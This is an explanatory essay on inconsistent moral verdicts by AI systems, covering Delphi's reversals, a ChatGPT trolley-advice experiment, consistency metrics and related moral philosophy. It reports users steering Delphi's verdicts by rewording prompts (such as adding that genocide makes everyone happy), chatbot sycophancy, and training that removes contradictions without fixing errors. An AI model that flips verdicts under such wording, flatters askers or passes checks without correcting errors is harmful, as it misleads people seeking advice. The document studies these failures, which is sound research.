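# Inconsistent moral judgements by machines and the demand that they answer to reasons

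## What is the problem, and where did it first show?

An artificial intelligence system is morally inconsistent when it tends to give conflicting verdicts on cases that do not differ in any way that matters. A verdict here is the answer to a moral question, such as "wrong", "permissible" or "the narrator is at fault". The subject lies between machine ethics, which studies how machines might make or assist moral decisions, and the testing of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also touches an old question in philosophy, since most people expect anyone who claims to judge to treat like cases alike.

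An early example comes from Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in an act or a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict. It returned "okay" for "having an abortion" and "murder" for "aborting a baby". The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021) reported these answers among several similar reversals. The two phrases form a minimal pair, meaning two cases that differ in only one chosen feature, here the wording.

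People disagree deeply about abortion, and yet someone on either side can see that a system giving both answers has gone wrong somewhere. That is one reason why a reversal is more troubling than a single wrong answer: it exposes a fault without anyone having to settle the moral question first. It also casts doubt on the answer that happens to be right. A person with a mistaken but steady view at least has a view, which others can predict, argue with and perhaps correct. If the verdict turns on a synonym, then the facts of the act did not fix it, and whoever picks the words can pick the answer. (One might reply that "baby" suggests a late pregnancy, so that the two phrases describe different acts. Disputes over which differences count come up constantly in this field.)

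### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. They have the model predict each next fragment, then adjust its internal numbers to make the real continuation slightly more probable. The model underneath Delphi has 11 billion of these numbers. After enough training, a model can continue almost any text fluently, including moral talk, because people often criticize one another's conduct on the internet.

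A second stage of training narrows the model's behaviour. Delphi's developers trained it further on moral questions and their answers. Chatbot makers also ask people to rate or compare sample answers, then adjust the model to make the kinds of answer people preferred more likely.

A chatbot builds its answer piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from the likely continuations, with the likelier ones drawn more often. If a chatbot has a 60% chance of approving of some act and a 40% chance of condemning it, two people who send the identical question will get opposite verdicts 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4, doubled because either person may get the approval).

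Wording can also change the answer. The text is the model's only information about the case, so rewording it changes the input and can change the probability of each answer. If developers turn off random sampling so that the model always picks the most likely continuation, the same question will normally get the same answer. But a synonym can still reverse a verdict that was favoured by only 51% to 49%. Repeatability, which means giving the same verdict when the identical question is asked again, is therefore different from robustness, which means giving the same verdict when only morally irrelevant features change.

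### Delphi

*Delphi* (2021), the paper that Liwei Jiang and colleagues released with the website, illustrates its aim by contrasting "helping a friend", which is generally good, with "helping a friend spread fake news", which is not. A broad rule about helping friends would miss this difference, so the team avoided rules and worked from about 1.7 million examples, a collection they named the Commonsense Norm Bank.

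Each example pairs a short description with a judgement. Many of the descriptions came from Reddit, particularly a forum where people recount a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, supplied the judgements through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The team started with T5, a Google language model that colleagues had already trained further on common-sense questions. They then trained it again on the Norm Bank.

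The arithmetic of that last step helps to explain what followed. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, write the collection as pairs (sₙ, jₙ), where sₙ is a description and jₙ is what a worker wrote about it. Training of this sort, they presume, minimises the quantity

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ),

where p(jₙ | sₙ) is the probability that the model gives to the worker's judgement on seeing the description. The sum shrinks as the model puts more probability on what the workers wrote. Each pair contributes its own term, and no term compares the verdicts on two descriptions of the same act. Whatever robustness Delphi had was a by-product of having seen many similar sentences.

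By the team's measure, the training worked very well. In the first paper, crowd workers accepted 92.1% of Delphi's answers, against 52.3% for GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022). The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports 92.8% agreement with the workers' labels on examples that the team had held back from training. Accuracy in this sense means matching what crowd workers would say. The measure also tests each case in only one wording, so a system could score 92% and still reverse its judgement when any test item is paraphrased.

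Delphi's public site drew 3 million unique queries in a few weeks, and its accuracy on them fell to a little over 80%, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*. Visitors soon learned to change its verdicts by rewording their questions. Delphi condemned "drunk driving" but approved of "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". It stopped condemning genocide when somebody added that it made everybody happy. Adding "without apologizing" to a harmless phrase such as "making pancakes" changed the verdict to "rude". Nautilus found that Delphi called it "okay" to tell a Christian that God does not exist but "wrong" to tell a Muslim the same, though only one word had changed.

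Within days the institute added a disclaimer to the site, and soon afterwards it added terms with three boxes to tick before asking anything. The researchers put filters on the output. A feature for comparing two acts, which had ranked being straight as more acceptable than being gay, disappeared. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan wrote for the Carnegie Council that some of the most laughable or inconsistent verdicts had gone by version 1.0.4, including one against violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children. But the institute conceded in the new terms that users could still draw offensive statements out of the system. Such filters deal with sentences that somebody has already found, but they don't change the process that produced them, and users can always find new ways to phrase a question.

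Delphi's answers reflected a recognisable general outlook rather than noise. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, put standard psychological questionnaires to the updated system, rewriting each item in several ways. On one set of statements, Delphi agreed with every original and every rephrasing, and rejected almost every direct negation. Across the questionnaires, it gave most weight to care and fairness, roughly as young North Americans do. But milder wording, such as a "sometimes" or a "rarely", could change its verdict, so someone who asked about a particular case could not rely on the answer.

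### The case against averaging

Most of the mockery of Delphi was about particular answers, but Talat and colleagues attacked the whole project. Their paper has a section titled "Unsafe at Any Accuracy".

They began by auditing the data. Many of the judgements are not moral ones. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sound medical advice but has little to do with ethics. Its answer to both coffee for Mormons and coffee in pregnancy was "you shouldn't", the same wording for a religious rule and a health warning. The descriptions also leave out most of the circumstances, and some are ambiguous. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", one of the team's own examples, the cheeseburger may be the weapon or something the victim has. Where the source collections recorded who the workers were, the workers were overwhelmingly white and American.

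The main argument is that a collection of moral judgements can describe what a population thinks but is unsuitable as a guide to conduct. A survey of opinion should include conflicting judgements, because people disagree, and Delphi's developers described their system as a model of descriptive ethics. But a system that returns "it's wrong" is telling somebody what not to do, and Talat and colleagues hold that any such output is normative whatever its makers intend. A guide to conduct that absorbs everyone's conflicting views will contradict itself, and they argue that averaging those views does not solve the problem. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox lands near the truth because the ox has a weight, but the average moral opinion of a time and place has no similar claim to be correct. They point to the hostility towards Roma people that majorities hold in parts of Europe today.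 Societies revise their morals through open dispute, which a machine issuing verdicts cuts short. When the machine errs, there is no one to hold to account, since the workers never gave that verdict and the model is not an agent.

This explains the abortion reversal rather well. People who write "aborting a baby" and people who write "having an abortion" tend to hold different views, and a model fitted to all of them will reproduce the view of whichever group uses similar phrasing. The Verge guessed at much the same cause. The explanation fits the genocide reversal poorly, because hardly any crowd worker can have approved of genocide on any condition. A more likely cause there is that phrases about making people happy mostly accompanied harmless acts in the training data, so the phrase pulled the verdict towards approval regardless of what came before it. That failure to generalise correctly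 could occur even in a system trained on the judgements of one perfectly consistent person.

The charge about averaging would also stand even if Delphi never contradicted itself, because it would still present the opinions of a particular group of Americans as though they were instructions. Jiang and colleagues accept part of this. They release the Norm Bank as a record of its participants' judgements without vouching for them, and they trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgements of cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice must be able to overrule those patterns, and the team agrees that a system like Delphi needs such constraints from above. The remaining disagreement is partly about presentation. The site carried a notice that its answers were extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers, but the answers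 themselves were worded as verdicts, such as "it's wrong", rather than as reports of what most of those workers would say.

### ChatGPT on killing one to save five

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others. They worded the question in several ways and opened a fresh conversation each time. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) reports that some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, in well-phrased paragraphs that were "not particularly deep".

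This is thin evidence of inconsistency. The study kept three answers on each side for an experiment and does not report how often each side came up. Each new answer involved both a change of wording and a fresh random draw, so the results don't show whether robustness or repeatability failed. The conclusion that ChatGPT "lacks a firm moral stance" holds either way.

The experiment that followed is more important because it tested whether the inconsistency matters to anybody. Participants read one of two versions of the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger. Before answering,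 each participant saw one of the six ChatGPT answers. In half of the conditions the researchers named ChatGPT as the source, and in the other half they attributed the same text to a moral advisor. There were 24 conditions in total, combining two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two named sources and three versions of each answer.

The team recruited 1,851 US residents and, following a preregistered plan, analysed the 767 who could afterwards correctly identify their adviser and the advice. The advice shifted judgement in both dilemmas. In the bridge case, whether most participants thought it right to push the stranger depended on which answer they had read. Naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference (p = 0.054 for the bridge, 0.622 for the switch), though the bridge result is compatible with a slightly weaker effect when people knew that the adviser was a machine.

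The researchers then asked participants whether they would have judged the same way without the advice, and 80% said they would. To check this, the team worked out the judgement each participant claimed they would have made without advice. If people could discount the advice, these hypothetical judgements should have been the same in the group advised for the sacrifice and the group advised against it. They differed, and in three of the four comparisons by about as much as the actual judgements did. Only 67% of participants thought the others would have judged the same way without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

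Two features of the study's design limit its findings. Every participant received advice, so the study measures the difference between being told yes and being told no, but not how far either answer moved people from the judgement they would have made without advice. The study also excluded the 59% of participants who failed the recall questions. Those who remained had paid attention to the advice and may well be the people it influenced most. Two later studies with 1,925 participants in total, reported in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), also found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions, about as much as expert advice did. Some decisions were resistant to it, particularly those based on negative emotions.

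If the effect is even roughly as large as Krügel and colleagues found, an inconsistent adviser does harm by leading people with the same dilemma to opposite convictions. The difference comes from a phrase or a random draw, yet each person believes the conviction is their own. ChatGPT receives about one billion user messages a day, according to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, a later study of how its moral leanings changed between versions. An unknown share of those messages ask for moral advice. Telling users that they are talking to a machine evidently does not protect them. Krügel and colleagues would like chatbots to decline moral questions or give the arguments on both sides, but they doubt that this will be enough, because a program that recognises the trolley problem may miss the moral question in an everyday one. They have more hope in teaching people to ask for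 the opposing case.

### Two faults

The reversals above are all versions of one fault, in which the verdict changes although nothing morally relevant has changed. The opposite fault is to give the same verdict in two cases despite a morally relevant difference between them, one that bears on what should be done. It attracts less attention because it looks like steadiness.

Delphi's developers built it largely to overcome this second fault. In their favourite example, killing a bear is "wrong", killing a bear to save a child is "okay", and killing a bear to please a child is "wrong". Jiang and colleagues report that small changes of context like these stumped GPT-3 and GPT-4. Delphi often handled them correctly. It judged that ignoring a phone call from one's boss was "bad", and still bad with "during workdays" added, but justifiable "if I'm in a meeting". But it sometimes showed the same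 fault. When Allen and Karlan asked about buying Christmas presents for one's children, Delphi called spending $15 "reasonable" and spending $15 million "okay". It did not answer "wasteful" until the sum reached $15 billion.

Reducing one fault tends to worsen the other. A system that answered "it's wrong" to everything would be perfectly robust but useless. One that responds to every added clause will handle the meeting and the endangered child correctly, but will also be swayed by "if it makes everyone happy". The Verge noted at the time that the sensitivity to detail behind Delphi's more impressive answers also made it easy to game. In the potatoes example, "violently" shouldn't change the verdict, but in a great many other sentences it should, so a system has to work out from the rest of the sentence whether the violence could hurt anyone.

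AI systems have become far more capable since these two episodes. Delphi returned a phrase, while the leading models of late 2026 can complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Earlier models had already made progress on Delphi's own test. Without worked examples, GPT-3 matched the crowd workers 60.2% of the time and GPT-4 79.5%, although this score does not measure how often a change of wording flips the verdict.

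## What does it mean for moral judgements to be consistent, and how is it measured?

A test of consistency compares a system's own answers to related questions, and the tester has to decide beforehand how those answers should relate. Delphi's developers instead scored the system by counting how often its answers matched those of crowd workers.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks for repeatability, robustness and coherence. Lazar calls repeatability "consistency", a word that many authors use for the whole subject. Tests for bias are tests of robustness, since a defendant's race shouldn't alter the verdict. So are tests for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to side with whoever is asking. Coherence concerns cases that differ in a morally relevant way. The verdicts on these cases may not need to differ, but they should make sense together.

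Coherence is hard to define. Suppose a system answers that someone must repay a friend's loan of $50 but may keep a loan of $5,000. Logic allows both verdicts, but they don't fit together unless some further fact explains the difference, such as the friend having forgiven the larger debt. Lazar draws on reflective equilibrium, Rawls's name for adjusting judgements about cases and general principles to each other until they agree. On this view, a clash is a reason to revise something, possibly the earlier verdict. Lazar considers coherence the most important of these properties because current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a question. If a model's justifications also have to fit together across many cases, people have better grounds for predicting what it will do in a new one. One way to test coherence is to vary a quantity, such as the number of people helped,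 and check that the model's preference moves in the right direction.

Engineers separate repeatability from robustness in much the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows the distinction from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to assess AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It treats both properties as independent of capability, so a weak system can be more dependable within its range than a very capable one.

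### Conflicts between stated principles

A system can give contradictory principles even when its verdicts agree. It might condemn one lie on the grounds that lying is always wrong, then condemn another for doing more harm than good and add that a kind lie would have been fine.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, searched for such conflicts using deontic logic, a formal language with symbols for "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden". In one of their four scenarios, a dying woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is. Her child answers that he is at the grocery store, although he died five years ago. For each scenario, the team wrote three prompts that stressed duty, three that stressed consequences and three that stressed character, and gave them to three fairly small models. Human annotators and an AI system translated the answers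 into logical formulas, and the team compared the three answers in each set, pair by pair. In the dementia scenario, 78% of the pairs from the duty prompts conflicted.

That is seven pairs out of nine, and some of the conflicts are weak. In the example Nokhiz and colleagues work through, one answer made the rightness of the choice depend on "motivations and consequences", and the other on weighing honesty against harm. They counted this as a conflict because the two conditions are not the same, but a person could accept both. The two prompts also asked about different acts, lying to the mother in one and telling her the truth in the other. In a second example, about funds for library branches, the formula for one answer makes it obligatory to fund the smaller branches evenly and the formula for the other permits favouring the busy ones, which is a real contradiction. But the first answer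 had called its policy "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", which need not mean obligatory. Contradictions between formulas are easy to check, but the result depends on hard decisions about how to translate the answers into formulas.

An earlier measure, from *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), uses similarity of meaning instead of logic. The researchers collected the rules of thumb that a model gave for several paraphrases of a question, converted each rule into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. Their score is 1 − I/log n, where n is the number of rules and I is an entropy that rises as the rules diverge. The score is easy to automate, but similar rules can be incompatible, such as "lie to spare people pain" and "never lie to spare people pain", which have the same subject and nearly the same words.

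### Stable answers and correct answers

In measurement theory, a procedure is reliable if it gives stable results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Consistency tests check reliability, so a system that answers "wrong" to every question passes any test of repeatability or robustness.

Real systems also make many stable mistakes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, which have an answer key. They varied each question in up to ten ways, for instance by paraphrasing it or reordering the options, and scored the consistency of each model's answers from 0 to 1. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% scored 0.8 or more, so accepting every stable answer would have meant accepting most of the errors. Stability was still informative, since about 6% of the high-scoring answers were wrong, compared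 with 34% of the rest. The corresponding figure for moral questions is unknown, and contested moral questions have no agreed answer key from which to calculate it.

### The common measures

The simplest measure is the flip rate. If vᵢ is the verdict on case i and v′ᵢ is the verdict on its altered version, then over N cases

flip rate = (number of cases where vᵢ ≠ v′ᵢ) / N.

A low flip rate can be misleading when one verdict is very common. Imagine a system that ignores the question and answers "wrong" at random 95% of the time. Two of its answers will match in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases, so its flip rate is only 9.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

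κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate that chance would produce given how common each verdict is. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the random system just described. For a system that always answers "wrong", kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. This is reasonable, because such answers carry no information about the cases.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used kappa to check their labelling. They took quarrels from the Reddit forum that had also supplied Delphi and allowed five verdicts, such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". Two people sorted a sample of free-form chatbot answers into these categories and agreed on 66.1% of them (κ = 0.57). They agreed on 88.7% when the question was simply whether the narrator was to blame, but kappa rose only to 0.76 because they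 would have agreed on about half by chance. When people disagree this often about how to sort the answers, some of the verdict flips in a study of free-form answers will come from the sorting rather than the model.

To measure repeatability, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model the same question 15 times and calculated the normalized entropy of its verdicts:

NE = −(1 / log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if the runs spread evenly over all the verdicts. A split of 90% to 10% scores 0.47 with two possible verdicts but 0.20 with five, so readers shouldn't compare scores across studies that offer different numbers of options. Entropy also takes no account of which verdicts are involved. Wavering between "self at fault" and "all at fault" counts the same as wavering between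 blaming and clearing the narrator.

Some researchers negate the question instead of rewording it. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked models whether they agreed that somebody "should" do something and, separately, that the person "should not". They reversed the answers to the negated version to put both on one scale, then took the gap between the highest and lowest rates of endorsement as their Negation Sensitivity Index. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but optional can consistently reject both statements, so Elkins and Chun treat the index as an upper limit on instability. Only one of the 198 hand-coded answers explicitly took that view. Forcing a choice between "agree" and "disagree" distorted the results more, overstating real endorsement by 38%. Models may also favour a word or a place in the list of answers, and *Decomposing Yes-No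 Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these biases from a model's stance on a dilemma.

### How much of a flip rate is noise?

Suppose a model answers "permissible" to some question with probability p = 0.9. Two runs on the identical text will differ 2(0.9)(0.1) = 18% of the time. This is the noise floor for that question. (Rabanser and colleagues use a rescaled version of the same quantity, (2p − 1)², which equals 1 minus twice the noise floor.) Now suppose a second wording lowers the probability to q = 0.6. The expected flip rate between the two wordings is

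p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.9(0.4) + 0.1(0.6) = 42%.

Of the 42%, 18 points would have appeared without any rewording, so only 24 points are due to the wording.

Those 24 points combine two effects. The second wording made "permissible" less likely, and it also made the model less predictable, since two runs on the second wording alone would differ 48% of the time. The flip rate is 9 points above the average of the two noise floors, which is 33%. This excess always equals (p − q)², so it depends only on how far the probability moved. To measure it, researchers have to repeat the altered question as well as the original. If they repeat only the original, they can miss an effect. For example, if the rewording had raised the probability from 0.9 to 0.95, the flip rate would have been 14%, below the original's noise floor of 18%.

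The noise floor also has to match the way the study counts flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original question three times, and their noise floor is the share of questions on which the three runs were not unanimous. But they counted a flip when a single answer to the altered question differed from the majority of those three runs. If a model gives its usual answer to a question 90% of the time, three runs will disagree 27% of the time, while a fourth run of the same question will differ from their majority only 12% of the time. Their noise floor is therefore too high for the comparison, and a flip rate slightly below it doesn't show that the alteration had no effect.

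Elkins and Chun reran part of their study with random sampling switched off, and the models were just as sensitive to negation.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), had already found a way to separate noise from wording. They gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, and asked about every scenario in six forms that varied the phrasing and the order of the options. Their basic quantity is the action likelihood, the probability that a model chooses a given action when asked in one particular form, however it phrases that choice. They estimated it from five or ten samples per form. Averaging over the forms gives the marginal action likelihood, p̄. They then calculated two further measures:

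QF-E = the average, over forms z, of the entropy of p_z

QF-C = 1 − the average, over forms z, of KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

Here p_z is the model's distribution of choices under form z, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. QF-E (question-form-specific action entropy) is high when a model is unsure even within a single form, and QF-C (question-form consistency) is low when its choices change from form to form. With equal weights on the forms, the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of p̄, equals QF-E (the part due to noise) plus 1 − QF-C (the part due to the form of the question). For the wordings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the total is 0.81 bits, with 0.72 from noise and 0.09 from wording.

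The two measures distinguish models that look identical on average. A model that always picks the first option and a model that picks at random will both choose each action half the time once the order varies, but the first scores 0 on both measures and the second scores 1. Scherrer and colleagues found milder versions of both patterns. Some small OpenAI models were confident within each question form but changed their choice between forms, while some small models from Google and the BigScience project were about equally unsure in all of them. Newer models' choices vary less. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) applies the marginal action likelihood to these models and finds that most are decisive on any given scenario.

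### What flips imply about error

A flip rate also limits how often a system can be right. Take N pairs of equivalent cases, and assume that each pair has one right verdict, which holds for both cases. If the two verdicts in a pair differ, at least one of them is wrong. When a share f of the pairs flip, there must be at least fN wrong verdicts among the 2N, so the error rate is at least

fN / 2N = f/2.

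A flip rate of 42% means that at least 21% of the verdicts are wrong, because each flipped pair contains at least one wrong verdict, whether noise or wording caused the flip. If only two verdicts are possible, each flipped pair also contains one right verdict, so the error rate is at most 1 − f/2, where f is the flip rate, or 79% in this example. If the flip rate is zero, the error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the bounds cannot be used to detect a system that answers "wrong" to everything.

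As with Delphi's reversal on abortion, we don't need to know which verdict in a pair is right to know that at least one is wrong. Someone who judges acts by their consequences and someone who judges them by duties may disagree about every case, but each will find at least 21% of the verdicts wrong by their own standard.

The bound fails if more than one verdict is acceptable. If reasonable people can disagree about whether to praise a friend's bad cooking, a system that approves of the white lie on Monday and advises against it on Tuesday has given two acceptable answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), argue that many moral questions have no single correct answer to score against. Lazar's own tests therefore assess whether an answer is reasonable, meaning well argued and within a socially acceptable range. The system may still have done something wrong, for instance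 if it told neither user that the other answer was defensible, but that would be a lack of candour, and the flip rate doesn't prove that either answer was mistaken.

The bound also assumes that the paired cases are equivalent, which is often disputable. If at most a share g of the pairs differ in some relevant way, the bound weakens to (f − g)/2, where f is the flip rate. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's altered dilemmas, and 94% passed every check. Even if the other 6% were all unsuitable, a flip rate of 20% would imply that at least 7% of verdicts were wrong, provided each pair had only one right answer.

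### Testing without an answer key

Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. They found that 75% compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, often one from crowd workers. Only 41% assessed consistency, and 15% assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe a general way to find errors without an answer key. It is meant for systems that surpass people at a task, whose answers no person can reliably mark. The tester chooses a relation P between questions and a relation Q that the right answers must satisfy whenever the questions satisfy P. If the questions satisfy P but the system's answers violate Q, at least one answer is wrong. In a paraphrase test, P is that the questions mean the same thing, and Q is that the answers are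 the same.

Q can also be a ranking, which lets the method test coherence as well as robustness. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records, then asked again after making each record better or worse. A worse record should never turn a refusal into bail, but it did for 78 suspects (5%). The researchers could identify these failures without deciding who deserved bail. In a separate test on forecasting, they asked the same question four times to check for randomness, which explained less than 20% of the large violations.

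These checks miss any error that is consistent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how much the checks miss when one model checks another. They used pairs of factual claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims has certainly made a mistake. A model that accepts only the false claim is also mistaken, but a tester without an answer key cannot distinguish it from a model that accepts only the true one. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 both also accept the true claim. Without the key, a tester can establish those 6 shared errors but will miss the other 4.

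A consistency check can become less informative when a system is trained to pass it, because the training may remove contradictions without correcting the errors that caused them. Improvement on one check also does not necessarily extend to others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large violations of the negation test fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large violations of the paraphrase test rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

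### Should the majority of many samples count as the answer?

A tester can ask a chatbot the same question many times and take the most common verdict. Lazar asks whether that verdict, rather than any single response, should count as the model's true answer. If single responses vary but together reliably favour one side, the model might be an erratic judge, or it might have a settled view that single responses don't always reflect.

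Voting can greatly lower or raise the flip rate. If the probability of "permissible" is 0.6, a majority of 101 draws will favour that verdict about 98% of the time. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, voting would therefore cut the flip rate from 42% to about 2%. But if the second wording had lowered the probability to 0.4, voting would have raised the flip rate from 58% to about 98%. Voting removes noise, but it also hides any effect of wording that leaves the majority verdict unchanged and magnifies any effect that reverses it.

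The argument for using the majority verdict across many samples is that a single sample depends partly on chance, while the underlying probabilities are a stable property of the model. Lazar expects that combining many samples will soon produce a fairly coherent moral agent, even if single samples still vary. However, people who ask a chatbot for advice usually see only one sample, as the participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiment did. Majority voting also gives the same verdict whether the samples split 51 to 50 or agree unanimously. And it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. In 78% of the high-consistency errors that Zhang and colleagues found, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant of the question.

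Taking a vote across different wordings of a question also requires deciding how much each wording counts. Scherrer and colleagues weighted their six forms equally, but they note that other weights could lead to different conclusions and that nobody knows how often real users would choose each form.

It is probably best to test whatever answer the user receives. If a company builds an adviser that takes 101 samples and reports the majority, its flip rate should be based on those majority answers. For an ordinary chatbot, the flip rate should be based on single samples. Researchers who want to know which way a model leans can still use the majority, but they should publish the split too, since a 51 to 50 majority could easily reverse the next time they ask.

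## When are two cases so alike that they need the same answer?

Counting flips cannot show which differences between cases matter, because the tester already judged that when pairing the cases. Moral philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about what could justify such a pairing.

### Supervenience and universalizability

If a bank manager does wrong by embezzling from customers, it seems impossible that another manager could do exactly the same thing, with the same motives, circumstances and results, and do nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* uses an embezzling manager to introduce the general claim that there can be no moral difference between two acts or situations without some natural difference. A natural difference is, roughly, one we can describe without moral words. Philosophers call this supervenience, following the Oxford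 philosopher R. M. Hare, who wrote about it in 1952. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* gives the example of two lies, which cannot differ in whether they are permissible without differing in something else, such as the liar's intentions.

Hare's other idea, universalizability, concerns the people who judge acts, whereas supervenience concerns the acts themselves. If I call a postbox red, I must say the same of anything like it in the relevant respect, or I have misused the word. Hare argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that "wrong" and "ought" work the same way. Someone who calls an act wrong must say the same of any act exactly like it, or like it in the relevant respects. A name cannot be a relevant respect, so "it was wrong because Ann did it" does not count as a reason.

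In Hare's best-known example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B says "I ought to have A imprisoned", B must also accept that C ought to have B imprisoned. B may try to escape by pointing to a difference, perhaps that A gambled the money away. Hare replies that B must then accept imprisonment in an imagined case where B is the gambler. Most people would withdraw the judgement at that point. But someone who sincerely accepts the principle even with the roles reversed has made no logical error. Hare called such people fanatics and admitted that his argument does not work against them.

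Both ideas require very little by themselves. Let s(x) be everything true of case x in non-moral terms, and V(x) its moral status. Supervenience is then the requirement that

if s(x) = s(y), then V(x) = V(y).

Strictly, no two actual cases meet the condition, since they at least happen at different times or to different people. To get a requirement that applies to real cases, we have to replace s(x) with r(x), the morally relevant facts about x:

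if r(x) = r(y), then V(x) = V(y).

Whether two verdicts conflict depends on what goes into r. If r includes too much, no two verdicts will ever conflict, and if it includes too little, sound distinctions will look like inconsistency. Logic doesn't settle what r should include. A person who lies to strangers but not to friends applies "don't lie" inconsistently but applies "don't lie to your friends" consistently. The second principle may well be flawed, for instance because it is partial, but that is a moral objection rather than a logical one.

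If two sentences describe the same case, with every fact the same, a judge who condemns the act under one description and approves of it under the other contradicts themselves. So does a judge who gives conflicting answers to the same question asked twice. But a short sentence can describe many different acts, as with Delphi's two phrases for abortion, and once the facts differ at all, someone has to decide whether the difference matters.

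### Two drownings

One way to test whether a difference between two cases matters is to hold everything else fixed. The most famous attempt is *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975). It argues against a doctrine the American Medical Association endorsed in December 1973, that doctors may sometimes stop treatment and let a patient die but may never kill one. Many people accept this doctrine because they think killing is worse in itself than letting someone die.

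Rachels describes two men who each stand to inherit a fortune if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith goes into the bathroom and drowns the child. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the child's head back under, and watches him drown. Smith killed and Jones let die, but the two cases otherwise match in motive, aim and result. If killing were worse in itself, Jones would have behaved less badly than Smith, and "I only let him die" would be at least a weak defence. Rachels finds it no defence at all, and concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference, including in hospitals.

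The two cases must involve the same motive, because in ordinary experience the motives for killing and letting die usually differ. Most killings people hear about are murders, while most cases of letting die they hear about involve doctors acting out of kindness. People therefore learn to think of killing as much worse than letting die, but according to Rachels the difference in motives explains the contrast.

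Rachels also argues from consistency using real cases. Some babies with Down's syndrome are born with a blocked intestine, which a fairly simple operation can correct. In the 1970s, parents and doctors sometimes decided against the operation and let the baby die, whereas a baby with Down's syndrome and a healthy intestine lived. Rachels calls this absurd, whatever one thinks of the babies' prospects. If such a life is worth preserving, the surgeon should operate. If the parents think it isn't, their reason is the syndrome, and the blockage is irrelevant. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die could still reply that the blockage does matter, because without it the baby would die only if somebody killed it. Rachels anticipates this reply and treats it as the source of the absurdity, but that won't persuade someone who is sure that killing is worse.

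### The additive fallacy

Rachels's move from the bathroom case to the hospital case assumes that a difference that doesn't matter in one matched pair can't matter in any other. The philosopher Shelly Kagan named this kind of reasoning the "contrast argument" and attacked it in *The additive fallacy* (1988). The assumption would hold if each factor added a fixed amount to the wrongness of an act, but Rachels never defends that view, and factors may combine in other ways.

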